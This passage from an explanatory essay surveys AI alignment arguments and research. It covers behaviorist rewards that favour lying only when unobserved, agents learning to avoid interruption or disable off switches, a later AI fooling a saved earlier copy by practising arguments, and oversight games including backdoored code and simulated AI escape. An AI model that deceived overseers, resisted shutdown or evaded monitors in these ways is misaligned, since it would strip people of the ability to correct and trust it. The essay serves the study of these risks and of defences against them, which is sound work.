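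Pope's explanation may also apply to AI more than he allows. If Byrnes is right that language models lose what they work out when a conversation ends, they have a milder version of the flaw that held animals back. A system that kept those lessons could improve quickly for much the same reason humans did, though probably by a much smaller factor.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In his review of the dispute, he instead uses a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and a reward function that makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves.

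Ev returns in 2025. People still avoid pain, like sweet things and have children. But they also drink cola, explore imaginary worlds from the sofa, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They use birth control, and nobody spends their life savings to become a sperm donor. The design of the brain has hardly changed, but people now have many more options. Ev's rewards produced the behavior she wanted when people had only the options available in her test.

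Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, in which a learner changes its own situation through what it discovers. Ev has seen mild cases, such as a burrowing animal that slowly alters the soil it lives in. More often, her creatures surprise her because something outside them has changed, such as the climate. Humans changed their own circumstances far faster than any other species, and each invention gave them choices their ancestors never faced. Similarly, an AI could pass every test its builders thought of, then invent a technology that none of the tests covered.

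It is less clear that Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not died out, still have children, and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional and could have had many different aims. He claims only that she would be surprised, which is a weaker claim than Soares's because a surprise can be harmless.

Readers of the review gave two reasons to expect harmless motives. One reader noted that people still try hard to avoid injury, even though cars have replaced many of the old dangers, and thought that a well-trained AI would keep an equally strong rule against killing people. Another argued that goals built from concepts carry over to new conditions better than goals built from sensations. Evolution could reward only what the body detects, such as sweetness, whereas AI developers can train a system on court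 judgments, works of philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt.

The second reason is a real advantage over Ev. Byrnes considers a plan of this kind, in which developers find, for example, an AI's concept of human flourishing and make it the AI's goal. The most he says for such plans is that they are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive unlimited learning without correction, including changes in how the AI understood the concept, and he knows of no historical precedent for this.

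### Builders who stay and watch

The most obvious objection to the story is that Ev was careless. Many of her surprises were predictable, and real builders can test a system in a sandbox, inspect its internals, and intervene while it runs. Byrnes hopes they will do better than Ev, but he thinks some developers already ignore the likely consequences of the drives they propose. He also warns that Ev's mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. His doubts about testing before release apply here too.

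He takes live supervision more seriously. Ev spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus while humans did as they liked, but people building real AI systems could check on them much more often. He says this "really changes the mental image", if it is possible. The optimists' first claim is that such supervision is possible.

When people and an AI discover something together, the people can judge it before anyone uses it. Byrnes is happy with this arrangement, which is how people mostly used AI when he wrote. He grants that the sharp left turn would not be a problem if AIs always thought about things the same way as their supervisors, had the same powers, and received continual correction. But he doubts those conditions will hold, and he expects people to stop being involved once AI can select and accumulate ideas without them.

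People might also stay in the loop without having real control. One reader suggested that an AI could predict the results of a plan while humans decided whether they liked them. Byrnes answered that an AI with a new understanding of society would have to choose which results to mention and which comparisons to draw. Suppose it reports that a new bus network will cut the average journey by ten minutes, but leaves out that one passenger in 20 will lose their only route. Officials could approve the plan based on a true statement and get a result they would have rejected. Byrnes fears that "nobody is at the wheel" if the AI has the understanding and the people have the values.

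Governments and courts already have this problem with human experts, and they partly solve it by hearing from experts on the other side. That could help with AI too, if the second adviser did not miss the same things as the first.

### Knowing what people want

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback. In such training, one model produces answers and another, the reward model, scores them. The conjecture is that the reward model usually handles unfamiliar material better than the model producing the answers. If judging outcomes is generally easier than bringing them about, a system's understanding of human values could stay ahead of its abilities.

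Millidge gives several reasons to believe this. Reward models are often tiny, sometimes a single layer on top of a much larger network. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Caution is also simpler for a judge, who can usually do fine by assuming that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, whereas an agent that has to achieve something must explore in the right way. People also discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns from human writing gets plenty of examples.

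Byrnes gives the example that he opposes making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one. An AI could learn the same preference from people before it or anyone else was able to make one, and it could ask them if it was unsure.

This is a good argument that advanced AI will understand what people want, but it is less persuasive about whether the AI will want the same things. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main problem is not that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want them to want. Soares likewise expected OpenMind's systems to do well on moral questions before they turned against their operators. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instill values in a system that learns partly by trial and error. Millidge also accepts that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the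 weaker model's errors, so a small reward model may be easy to fool as well as easy to train.

Byrnes asks whether an AI that developers had succeeded in making helpful would use its inventiveness only on the tasks people gave it. An AI that studies proteins might find new ways to think about proteins, but also new ways to satisfy its own drives. For example, people who once climbed hills for the view can now get something similar from a Zelda game. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires an AI to reflect on its own thinking, and that this leads to trouble. Byrnes is not sure, and says this step seems "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", which is much milder than his overall pessimism.

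Part of that pessimism comes from a different worry, that obedient AI would not be enough. Byrnes thinks the risks of government-funded research on dangerous viruses far outweigh its benefits, and an obedient AI would help with it. An AI that tried to talk governments out of the research would need good judgment, which Byrnes argues it could not get from the human preferences that led them to fund it. The AI could appeal to officials' preference for avoiding a pandemic, which they also hold, but it would then be deciding which of their preferences should take priority.

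Byrnes mentions another option, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could give AIs humanlike social and moral drives, then accept whatever the AIs came to want, much as each human generation trusts the next with the future. This would replace human oversight.

### Learning from each generation

Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data. He expects both routes to allow experiments along the way. To support this, he lists eight alignment methods, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent technical advances, such as more efficient arithmetic and better use of training data. He expects none of the advances to ruin any of the methods, although some methods may need adjusting.

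Researchers can check this by combining a method with an advance and measuring whether the method still works. The lists allow 8 × 11 = 88 such experiments. Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new kind of network may need new tools. He is also more worried about AIs that keep refining their own training data, since this could gradually shift their values away from human ones. He considers this risk manageable.

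The reader of Byrnes's review who expected computing costs to keep progress gradual cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. On this estimate, the computing power needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the accuracy desired. A 10% improvement would then multiply the computing power by:

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

At that price, developers would have to move in small steps. The reader made an exception for major algorithmic improvements and self-improving AI.

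Byrnes answers that the learner he has in mind would improve without being scaled up, which limits what all this evidence can show. If an alignment method works on nine generations of models that cannot build on their own discoveries, that is only weak evidence that it will work on a tenth that can. Still, if the transition takes as long as he guesses, the earliest learners of this kind might be weak enough to study safely. He expects people to waste that time, but this is a prediction about their choices and could be wrong.

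### Evidence from current systems

Several of the optimists' claims can be tested now. Besides Pope's 88 combinations, researchers can measure whether reward models handle unfamiliar material better than the models they score, and whether a model's behavior changes as it trains on its own output. Byrnes thinks such results cannot settle the main dispute, because the sharp left turn has not happened yet. Soares made a similar argument in 2022, writing that good answers to moral questions would not count as evidence against his view. He admitted this was inconvenient, since skeptics would probably remain skeptical until it was too late. By the same reasoning, bad behavior in current models would not show that he and Byrnes were right.

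Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, put the question to Byrnes in early 2026. Using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made Shapira slightly more optimistic, because it was so capable yet did what it was told. Byrnes had not become more optimistic, and said that Claude's apparent niceness was no evidence either way about more powerful AI in the future. He conceded that language models' abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess them beforehand. But he still put the chance of disaster at about 90%, and said that human oversight of the next kind of AI "seems far-fetched", because there would be too many AIs thinking too fast, and they might hide their intentions.

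In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) explains why the good behavior of current AI systems does not reassure him. He argues that language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. The other way to become highly capable is to choose actions for their results, which he thinks produces ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. In his example, a rule that lying is bad turns into a rule that getting caught is bad.

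Byrnes told Shapira that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers adds little to what language models learn by imitation. He cited research finding that the original model would almost always have found the solutions such training produces within 1,000 attempts. Picking one attempt out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and he estimated that imitation supplies hundreds or thousands of bits.

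To show what he thinks is missing, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. To invent whole new sciences, they would have to keep changing their weights, and they would have no human work in those fields to imitate. Something would have to determine which changes to keep. If changes were kept because they led to success, he expects the models would become more ruthless as the influence of human writing faded. If changes were kept only because they seemed right to the models, he expects errors would build up until the models got worse. He therefore thinks that superintelligence will come either from a different kind of AI or from language models that have lost much of their niceness.

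One reader of Byrnes's post questioned the link between success and ruthlessness, because humans also choose actions for their results, and social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. The reader suggested that a language model might pick up similar instincts by imitation and use them to decide what else to learn. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the process that changed the person. His reply gives a reason to doubt that language models could make progress in the box, but it doesn't show that their kindness would fade if they could.

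The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is some evidence that language models could make such progress, though solving one problem is much less than the box would require. Researchers can also test one consequence of Byrnes's account without waiting for superintelligence. If rewarding results makes AI ruthless, models should tend to behave worse as they receive more of that training, unless developers counteract it. Byrnes told Shapira that early models of this type showed a little ruthlessness, and that the companies then learned to limit it.

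## The view that careful design can replace constant supervision

If rewarding results tends to make AI ruthless, its builders could try rewarding something else. People choose a reward function before the learner starts, and they can still read it after the learned content becomes unreadable. Several researchers have proposed putting as much oversight as possible into the parts that people write. The system should then behave well, or at least accept correction, without anyone judging its thoughts one by one.

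### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes bases his design on the human brain, which he divides into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a desire for food when hungry. Byrnes thinks that even compassion and the desire for justice come from these drives, directly or indirectly.

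In a brain-like AI, the mostly hand-written part would play the role of the brain's steering subsystem. Byrnes explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that programmers could write any reward function they wanted. The wrong code would produce an AI that did not care whether people lived or died, and nobody yet knows what the right code is. But people could read this part and watch it run. Byrnes thinks they would lose much of that ability if an automated search designed the whole system.

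An essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews the evidence for this picture of the brain. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that these regions contain detailed instructions that evolved, while the cortex learns. The finding does not show how those instructions produce kindness. The essay calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

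### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

The obvious reward function is one that rewards good behavior and punishes bad behavior. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an observer could see from outside, such as the AI's actions and their effects. Nearly all the reward functions that AI researchers write about are behaviorist. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that with any behaviorist reward function, people can punish only the lies they catch.

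Suppose an AI has 100 chances to gain something by lying, and people would catch the lie in 90 of them. The AI scores 1 for a lie that people miss, -1 for a lie that they catch, and 0 for telling the truth.

| The AI's habit | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 |
| Always lies | 10 − 90 = −80 |
| Lies only when people will miss it | 10 |

Punishment teaches the AI that it shouldn't lie every time. But if the AI can learn to recognize the ten cases where people miss the lie, lying only in those cases earns more than honesty. If people caught 99 of the lies, lying only in the remaining case would still earn 1. Better detection makes dishonesty less profitable and the safe cases harder to recognize, but the reward favors complete honesty only if people catch every lie.

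Developers can also set traps, called honeypots, that look like chances to misbehave unseen. Byrnes supports using them to check an AI's behavior, but doubts that punishing an AI for falling for them would change what it wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to get out.

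One reader objected that training rewards only what an AI did over a limited period, so a long plan to gain power would succeed too late for training to reinforce it. Byrnes replied that an AI able to plan ahead could want things far beyond that period, citing his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He also conceded that reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy. His argument shows that behavior-based rewards give an AI a reason to deceive, but not how often training will produce an AI that does.

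### Predictors that score thoughts

People sometimes feel ashamed of a lie that nobody discovered, so some human drives seem to respond to thoughts as well as to visible behavior. Copying this in an AI is difficult because programmers write the steering code before the AI has learned anything, so they cannot know where in its learned model the concept of dishonesty will be.

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. The Asterisk essay explains them with the example of laughter. A baby laughs when tickled because innate circuits detect mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A predictor receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem and keeps the connections that help it predict the laugh. Years later, the predictor can respond to a joke. The steering subsystem still cannot interpret jokes, but it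 can use the predictor's signal.

In an AI, the process might work like this:

1. Programmers choose properties that matter to them, such as "this plan involves me being honest", and set up a predictor for each.
2. They train the predictors on labeled examples, such as videos with labels at the moments when someone is being honest.
3. They stop training the predictors and let the AI start work.
4. The predictors score each of the AI's thoughts as it occurs, and code that people wrote combines the scores into a reward.

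Since software does the scoring, the speed and number of the AI's thoughts are no longer an obstacle.

The way the code combines the scores matters. Suppose one plan scores 1 for honesty, 2 for avoiding harm and 50 for helpfulness, and another scores 9 for each. Adding the scores gives the first plan 53 and the second 27. Byrnes would rather give very high scores little extra weight, or set a minimum for each property. A minimum of 5 would reject the first plan for dishonesty and harm, however helpful it was.

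Predictors could also help people follow what an AI is thinking about. Byrnes suggests training as many as 30,000 of them, one for every word in a dictionary. Each would indicate whether a thought relates to its word, such as "abacus", and none would affect the reward. Programmers could use them for monitoring and debugging, although someone who learned that a plan involves money and a bank still wouldn't know whether it is a robbery.

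An AI that learns from a video of Alice deceiving Bob might come to dislike deception by anyone, but its builders want it to dislike deceiving people itself. It might then try to control people to stop them from lying. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and does not know how to solve it. Programmers could instead label the AI's own actions, but some of those actions might be dangerous, and the programmers would again punish only the lies they caught.

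Predictors may also become unreliable as the AI learns. If its model of the world changes but the honesty predictor doesn't, the predictor may start responding to something unrelated to honesty. Byrnes thinks a simple program could detect some signs of trouble, such as predictors diverging in new ways, and give a low score to any plan that produces them. The AI would then do nothing when in doubt, which is usually safe. But if it were in doubt about everything, programmers would probably make it less cautious until it became useful, and nobody knows whether enough caution would remain.

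Another of Byrnes's readers pointed out that his argument about lying also applies to any imperfect way of scoring thoughts. If a predictor misses some kinds of dishonest thought, training can favor them. Byrnes partly agreed. Scoring thoughts still has an advantage, because the predictor can respond to a plan before the AI acts on it, while a supervisor who judges behavior sees only the result. But the predictor must stay accurate while training rewards the AI for thoughts that score well.

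### Controlled and social-instinct designs

Builders who score thoughts for honesty already know what they want the AI to care about. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series he revised in 2026, Byrnes calls this a controlled design. The goal might be to obey instructions, or to invent a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. The twelfth part, *Two paths forward*, compares this with a social-instinct design, in which builders identify the innate drives that lead people to treat one another well and put a version of those drives in the reward function. The AI would then form its own goals, as a person does. Its builders would not know those goals in advance, so their confidence would have to come from understanding the process that produced them.

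Byrnes recommends working on both approaches, and the two could be combined in one system. He is somewhat more optimistic that social instincts can be made to work, because kind people exist, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled design. Programmers might also improve on human instincts. He thinks compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortunes come from separate circuits, so programmers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though this would probably have side effects.

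Byrnes says that such an AI will not be like a human in every respect, so people cannot rely on what they know of humans to predict its behavior. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a human brain has. Neuroscientists may also understand only part of the circuitry they are trying to copy. Builders would therefore need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes says nobody has written.

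An AI raised in a loving family would still need the right instincts, just as a wolf or a chimpanzee would. Raising it this way could also be very slow. At 1,000 times human speed, which Byrnes considers possible but uncertain, an AI could have 20 years of experience in about a week. If that upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation with people, the conversations alone would take about 30 weeks, unless several copies could talk at once and combine what they learned. A competitor that skipped them would finish much sooner. Byrnes suggests that the AI might learn mostly from videos, which can be played faster. But it would eventually leave any environment its builders designed and keep learning in the real world, which they do not control.

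A social-instinct design lets people endorse a process without knowing the outcome, the option that Byrnes called a cop-out. People sometimes have good reasons to do this. They may agree to a fair trial before they know the verdict, for example, because courts have a long record and a higher court can correct mistakes. The first social-instinct AI would have no such record, and people could correct its mistakes only if they had kept the power to do so. Parents trust the next generation without being able to control it, but their children have human brains and grow up among people. Endorsing the AI's development might still be reasonable, but people would no longer know what the system was becoming.

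### The Gödel machine

Byrnes's designs try to shape what an AI wants, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set a condition on how a machine may change itself. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential formulas inspired the design.

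The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements that it takes as true, about its hardware, its own starting software, its environment and its utility function, which says what counts as success. In the main example:

utility = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

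The search program produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it proves a statement of this form:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the old program and continuing to search

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the search program.

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the search program to find an alternative. This is because the value of continuing to search includes every rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose that switching now is worth 100, but continuing to search is worth 120 because a better rewrite would soon turn up. To switch, the machine would have to prove that 100 is greater than 120, which it cannot do if its axioms are sound. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because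 the first proof must take their effects into account.

The theorem assumes that people can express the utility function formally and that the axioms do not contradict one another. For the result to hold in the real world, the axioms must also be true. If a delivery robot's axioms state that roads are always dry, the robot might correctly prove that it should drive faster, and then crash in the rain. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will find a useful rewrite, or that people could read the new program, which might contain learning rules that no person wrote.

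A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. This protects the original goal from careless rewrites, whether that goal is good or bad. If Wiener's bottle factory ran on a Gödel machine whose utility was the number of bottles produced, the machine would not add sales to its utility function unless it proved that doing so would lead to more bottles. People would have to get the goal right before starting the machine, or keep some way to change the goal from outside.

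Useful proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine may have to pass up real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements. A more practical difficulty is that a proof has to cover the expected effects of a rewrite over the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is making part of the search program twice as fast, which clearly saves more time than the rewrite takes. It is much harder to prove that a new way of learning will work better on data the machine has not yet seen. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2003, but proofs about the real world also need accurate axioms about things like customers or the weather, which better proof search does not provide.

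Later self-improving systems mostly use weaker evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges its changes by running tests, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace each proof with statistical evidence that a change improves a chosen measure. They also limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes, because small risks add up. If a machine considers 100 useless changes and has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

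1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Stricter tests reduce this risk but reject more real improvements. They also measure only what people chose to test, so a statistical certificate that a system increases sales provides no evidence about its honesty.

### Safe interruptibility

A Gödel machine might also try to avoid being switched off. Schmidhuber notes that its utility function takes into account actions that extend the machine's life, and a longer life can bring more reward. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an AI system learns to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward.

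*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time each job takes, going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owner wants the boxes carried in. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch, because being shut down reduces its reward.

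Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, they update the estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the robot does something else, while Sarsa uses the action a′ that the robot takes next.

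A simplified version of the warehouse shows the difference. Going outside earns 0 at first. Once outside, the robot can carry in a box for 1 or stop for 0, and then the job ends. Let γ be 0.8 and α be 0.1. After many dry days, both methods value going outside at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Then it rains, and a person makes the robot stop. The estimates for going outside become:

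Q-learning: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.80

Sarsa: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.72

If people interrupt half of all trips, the Sarsa estimate eventually settles around 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the robot prefers to stay inside, while the Q-learning estimate stays at 0.8. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by changing one term, so that after an interruption the update uses an action the robot might have chosen itself instead of the one people forced on it.

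Even Q-learning works only if builders represent interruptions correctly. If the robot's records showed that it had tried to carry a box and received nothing, Q-learning would also lower its estimate for going outside to about 0.4. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior, so the records show that it stopped.

They prove that Q-learning still learns the best uninterrupted behavior if there is a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and if the robot keeps trying every action in each of them. This creates an awkward requirement for the off switch. If it always worked, the robot might never learn what happens when it continues, so the switch must sometimes fail. In one version of the proof, the chance that it works at step t is:

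1 − c / log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1

With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the switch would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Designers could choose a smaller c to make failures rarer, but the robot would then explore more slowly.

Orseau and Armstrong show that even an idealized learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in a very broad range of environments. This is a counterexample to earlier arguments that a superintelligent AI would resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI that accepts correction.

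The result covers only the part of that problem that concerns what a system learns from being interrupted. It assumes that people have already given the robot the right reward function and know when to interrupt it. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to protect its off switch, and might cut the cable if it were in the way. The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep returning to the same situations, but an AI that keeps inventing things, like the humans in the story of Ev, keeps creating new situations.

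Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. Their example is policy search, which adjusts behavior directly. Developers often use methods of this type to train language models. Having several learners adds another difficulty. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that an AI may learn from interruptions of other AIs as well as its own.

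### A veto for an earlier version

All these designs could still fail after months of learning, so Byrnes considers another safeguard. Builders could save a copy of an AI while they still trusted it, and later let that copy veto some of the AI's decisions. For example, a copy of a company's AI saved in January could review any large payment that the June version proposed. The copy would work much faster than a person and share many of the June version's concepts. Byrnes calls this a reasonable idea, perhaps a good one, but sees two weaknesses.

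One is that the later version might fool the earlier one. It knows everything the copy knew in January and has kept learning since. If it could obtain a copy of its reviewer, it could also practice in private. Suppose that each misleading argument has one chance in 1,000 of working, independently of the others. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of finding at least one that works is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

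Builders could make this harder by keeping the January copy secret and limiting how often the June version can ask for approval.

The other weakness is that the earlier version might block real improvements. For example, a copy saved before the AI revised its model of economics might reject a sound plan based on the revised model. Byrnes jokes that his younger self was "a naïve baby", and few adults would want their teenage selves to be able to veto their decisions.

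Replacing the copy every month would help it understand new ideas. But each version would then be compared only with the previous month's, and many small changes could add up to a large one without any reviewer objecting. Builders could keep both an old copy and a recent one, and ask people to decide when the two disagree. This would work best for decisions that people can understand without following all of the AI's reasoning, such as whether it may turn off its own monitoring.

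The review also has to happen before the AI acts. Luo and colleagues note that people can often restore a digital system from a saved copy, but restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken.

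## The view that AI systems can supervise the learning

Some researchers would have AI systems do much of the oversight, as when a saved copy of a system vetoes its successor's decisions. People cannot make 100 million judgments a second, but software can run as fast as the system it supervises, and developers can copy a supervisor as easily as a learner. AI supervisors are also cheap to run. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the running cost of an automated safety researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human one.

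AI supervisors might help with two problems. The first is the volume of AI work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) suggest that this volume could overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. A supervisor no more skilled than the system it watches could help with that. Most research on scalable oversight is about the second, harder problem of judging a system that is better than its supervisor at the task.

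### Debate, recursive reward modeling and weak-to-strong training

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, each replying to what the other has said. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, then reads the exchange and picks a winner. If training rewards the models for winning, it encourages each to expose the other's mistakes. For example, a manager who can't check a whole 200-page merger plan can still check page 140 if an opposing model points out that the page counts the same savings twice. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, which has no opposing model to point out mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a single model arguing for an answer while a weaker judge asks it questions.

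Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in the same year. It works in rounds:

1. People rate a model's work on easy tasks, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings.
2. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train an assistant.
3. People use the assistant to help them rate work on harder tasks, and those ratings train the next reward model.

Someone who could not judge a long medical review alone might use one AI assistant to check the statistics and another to check the citations. But each round of training carries over mistakes from the previous one. If the citation checker misses retracted studies, the next reward model may learn to give high scores to reviews that cite them.

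In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training as a way to study the problem with existing models. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers then compare the result with what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

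If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and correct labels would have brought the student to 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about the subject, and scattered mistakes in the teacher's labels do not form a pattern for it to learn. The student may still copy mistakes that the teacher makes consistently.

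### Four games between supervisors and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games, each between a supervisor and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured how the supervisor's chance of winning depended on the difference in ability between the two.

- In Mafia, five villagers act as supervisors. They discuss who among them is secretly the Mafia, a sixth player who eliminates one of them each night, and vote to remove a suspect each day.
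- In debate, two models argue for three rounds, and the supervisor decides which of them is right without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a working program so that it gives a wrong output for one chosen input. The supervisor then inspects the program and says whether it contains a backdoor.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company over five simulated months, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model tells the story and decides who won.

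The researchers used 14 models, nearly all of which played every game in both roles. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one as a supervisor and one as an opponent, using the Elo scale from chess:

chance that the supervisor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the supervisor has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

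In Mafia, debate and Wargames, supervisors gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In debate and Wargames, smarter opponents hardly did better. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponents more. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often but were no better at disguising them. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for procedures that give the supervisor a head start and reward its intelligence more than its opponent's.

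### Many small gaps instead of one large one

If a supervisor is too weak to judge a much stronger system, it might judge a slightly stronger one. Once developers trust that system, it can supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

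In one of their examples, the target system is 500 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The game also favors supervisors, giving them a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If developers split the climb into n equal steps:

supervisor's deficit at each step = 500/n − 200

chance that every step succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^(deficit/400))]ⁿ

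| Steps | Supervisor's deficit at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points (a lead) | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | −100 points (a lead) | 64% | 11% |

With two steps, the chance of success at each step nearly triples, but the chance of getting through both rises only from 15% to 18%. Further steps lower the overall chance. The size of the head start matters far more than the number of steps. With a head start of 600 points instead of 200, a single step would succeed 64% of the time and a chain of three 79%. With no head start, a single step is always the best choice, and here it would succeed only 5% of the time.

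Engels and colleagues applied this method to their four games, using the best number of steps for each. For a target 400 points above the first supervisor, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random.

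These are rough estimates. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pairing the researchers tested. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and misbehaved only because they were instructed to. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, but if all the supervisors share a blind spot, a system that deceives one may also deceive the others.

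A chain of supervisors for a learner that never stops improving has no last step. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if any single failure were permanent:

time until the chance of keeping control falls to 50% = [ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)] × time between checks

where p is the chance that any one check fails. With monthly checks that each have a 1% chance of failing, this comes to 69 months, or a little under six years. People might do better than this if they noticed a failure in time to return to an earlier version.

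### Debate in 2026

Newer experiments give debate some support, though how much it helps depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer. Debate helped weak judges do better at scoring stronger models for training. But the paper also notes that AI critics sometimes invent problems.

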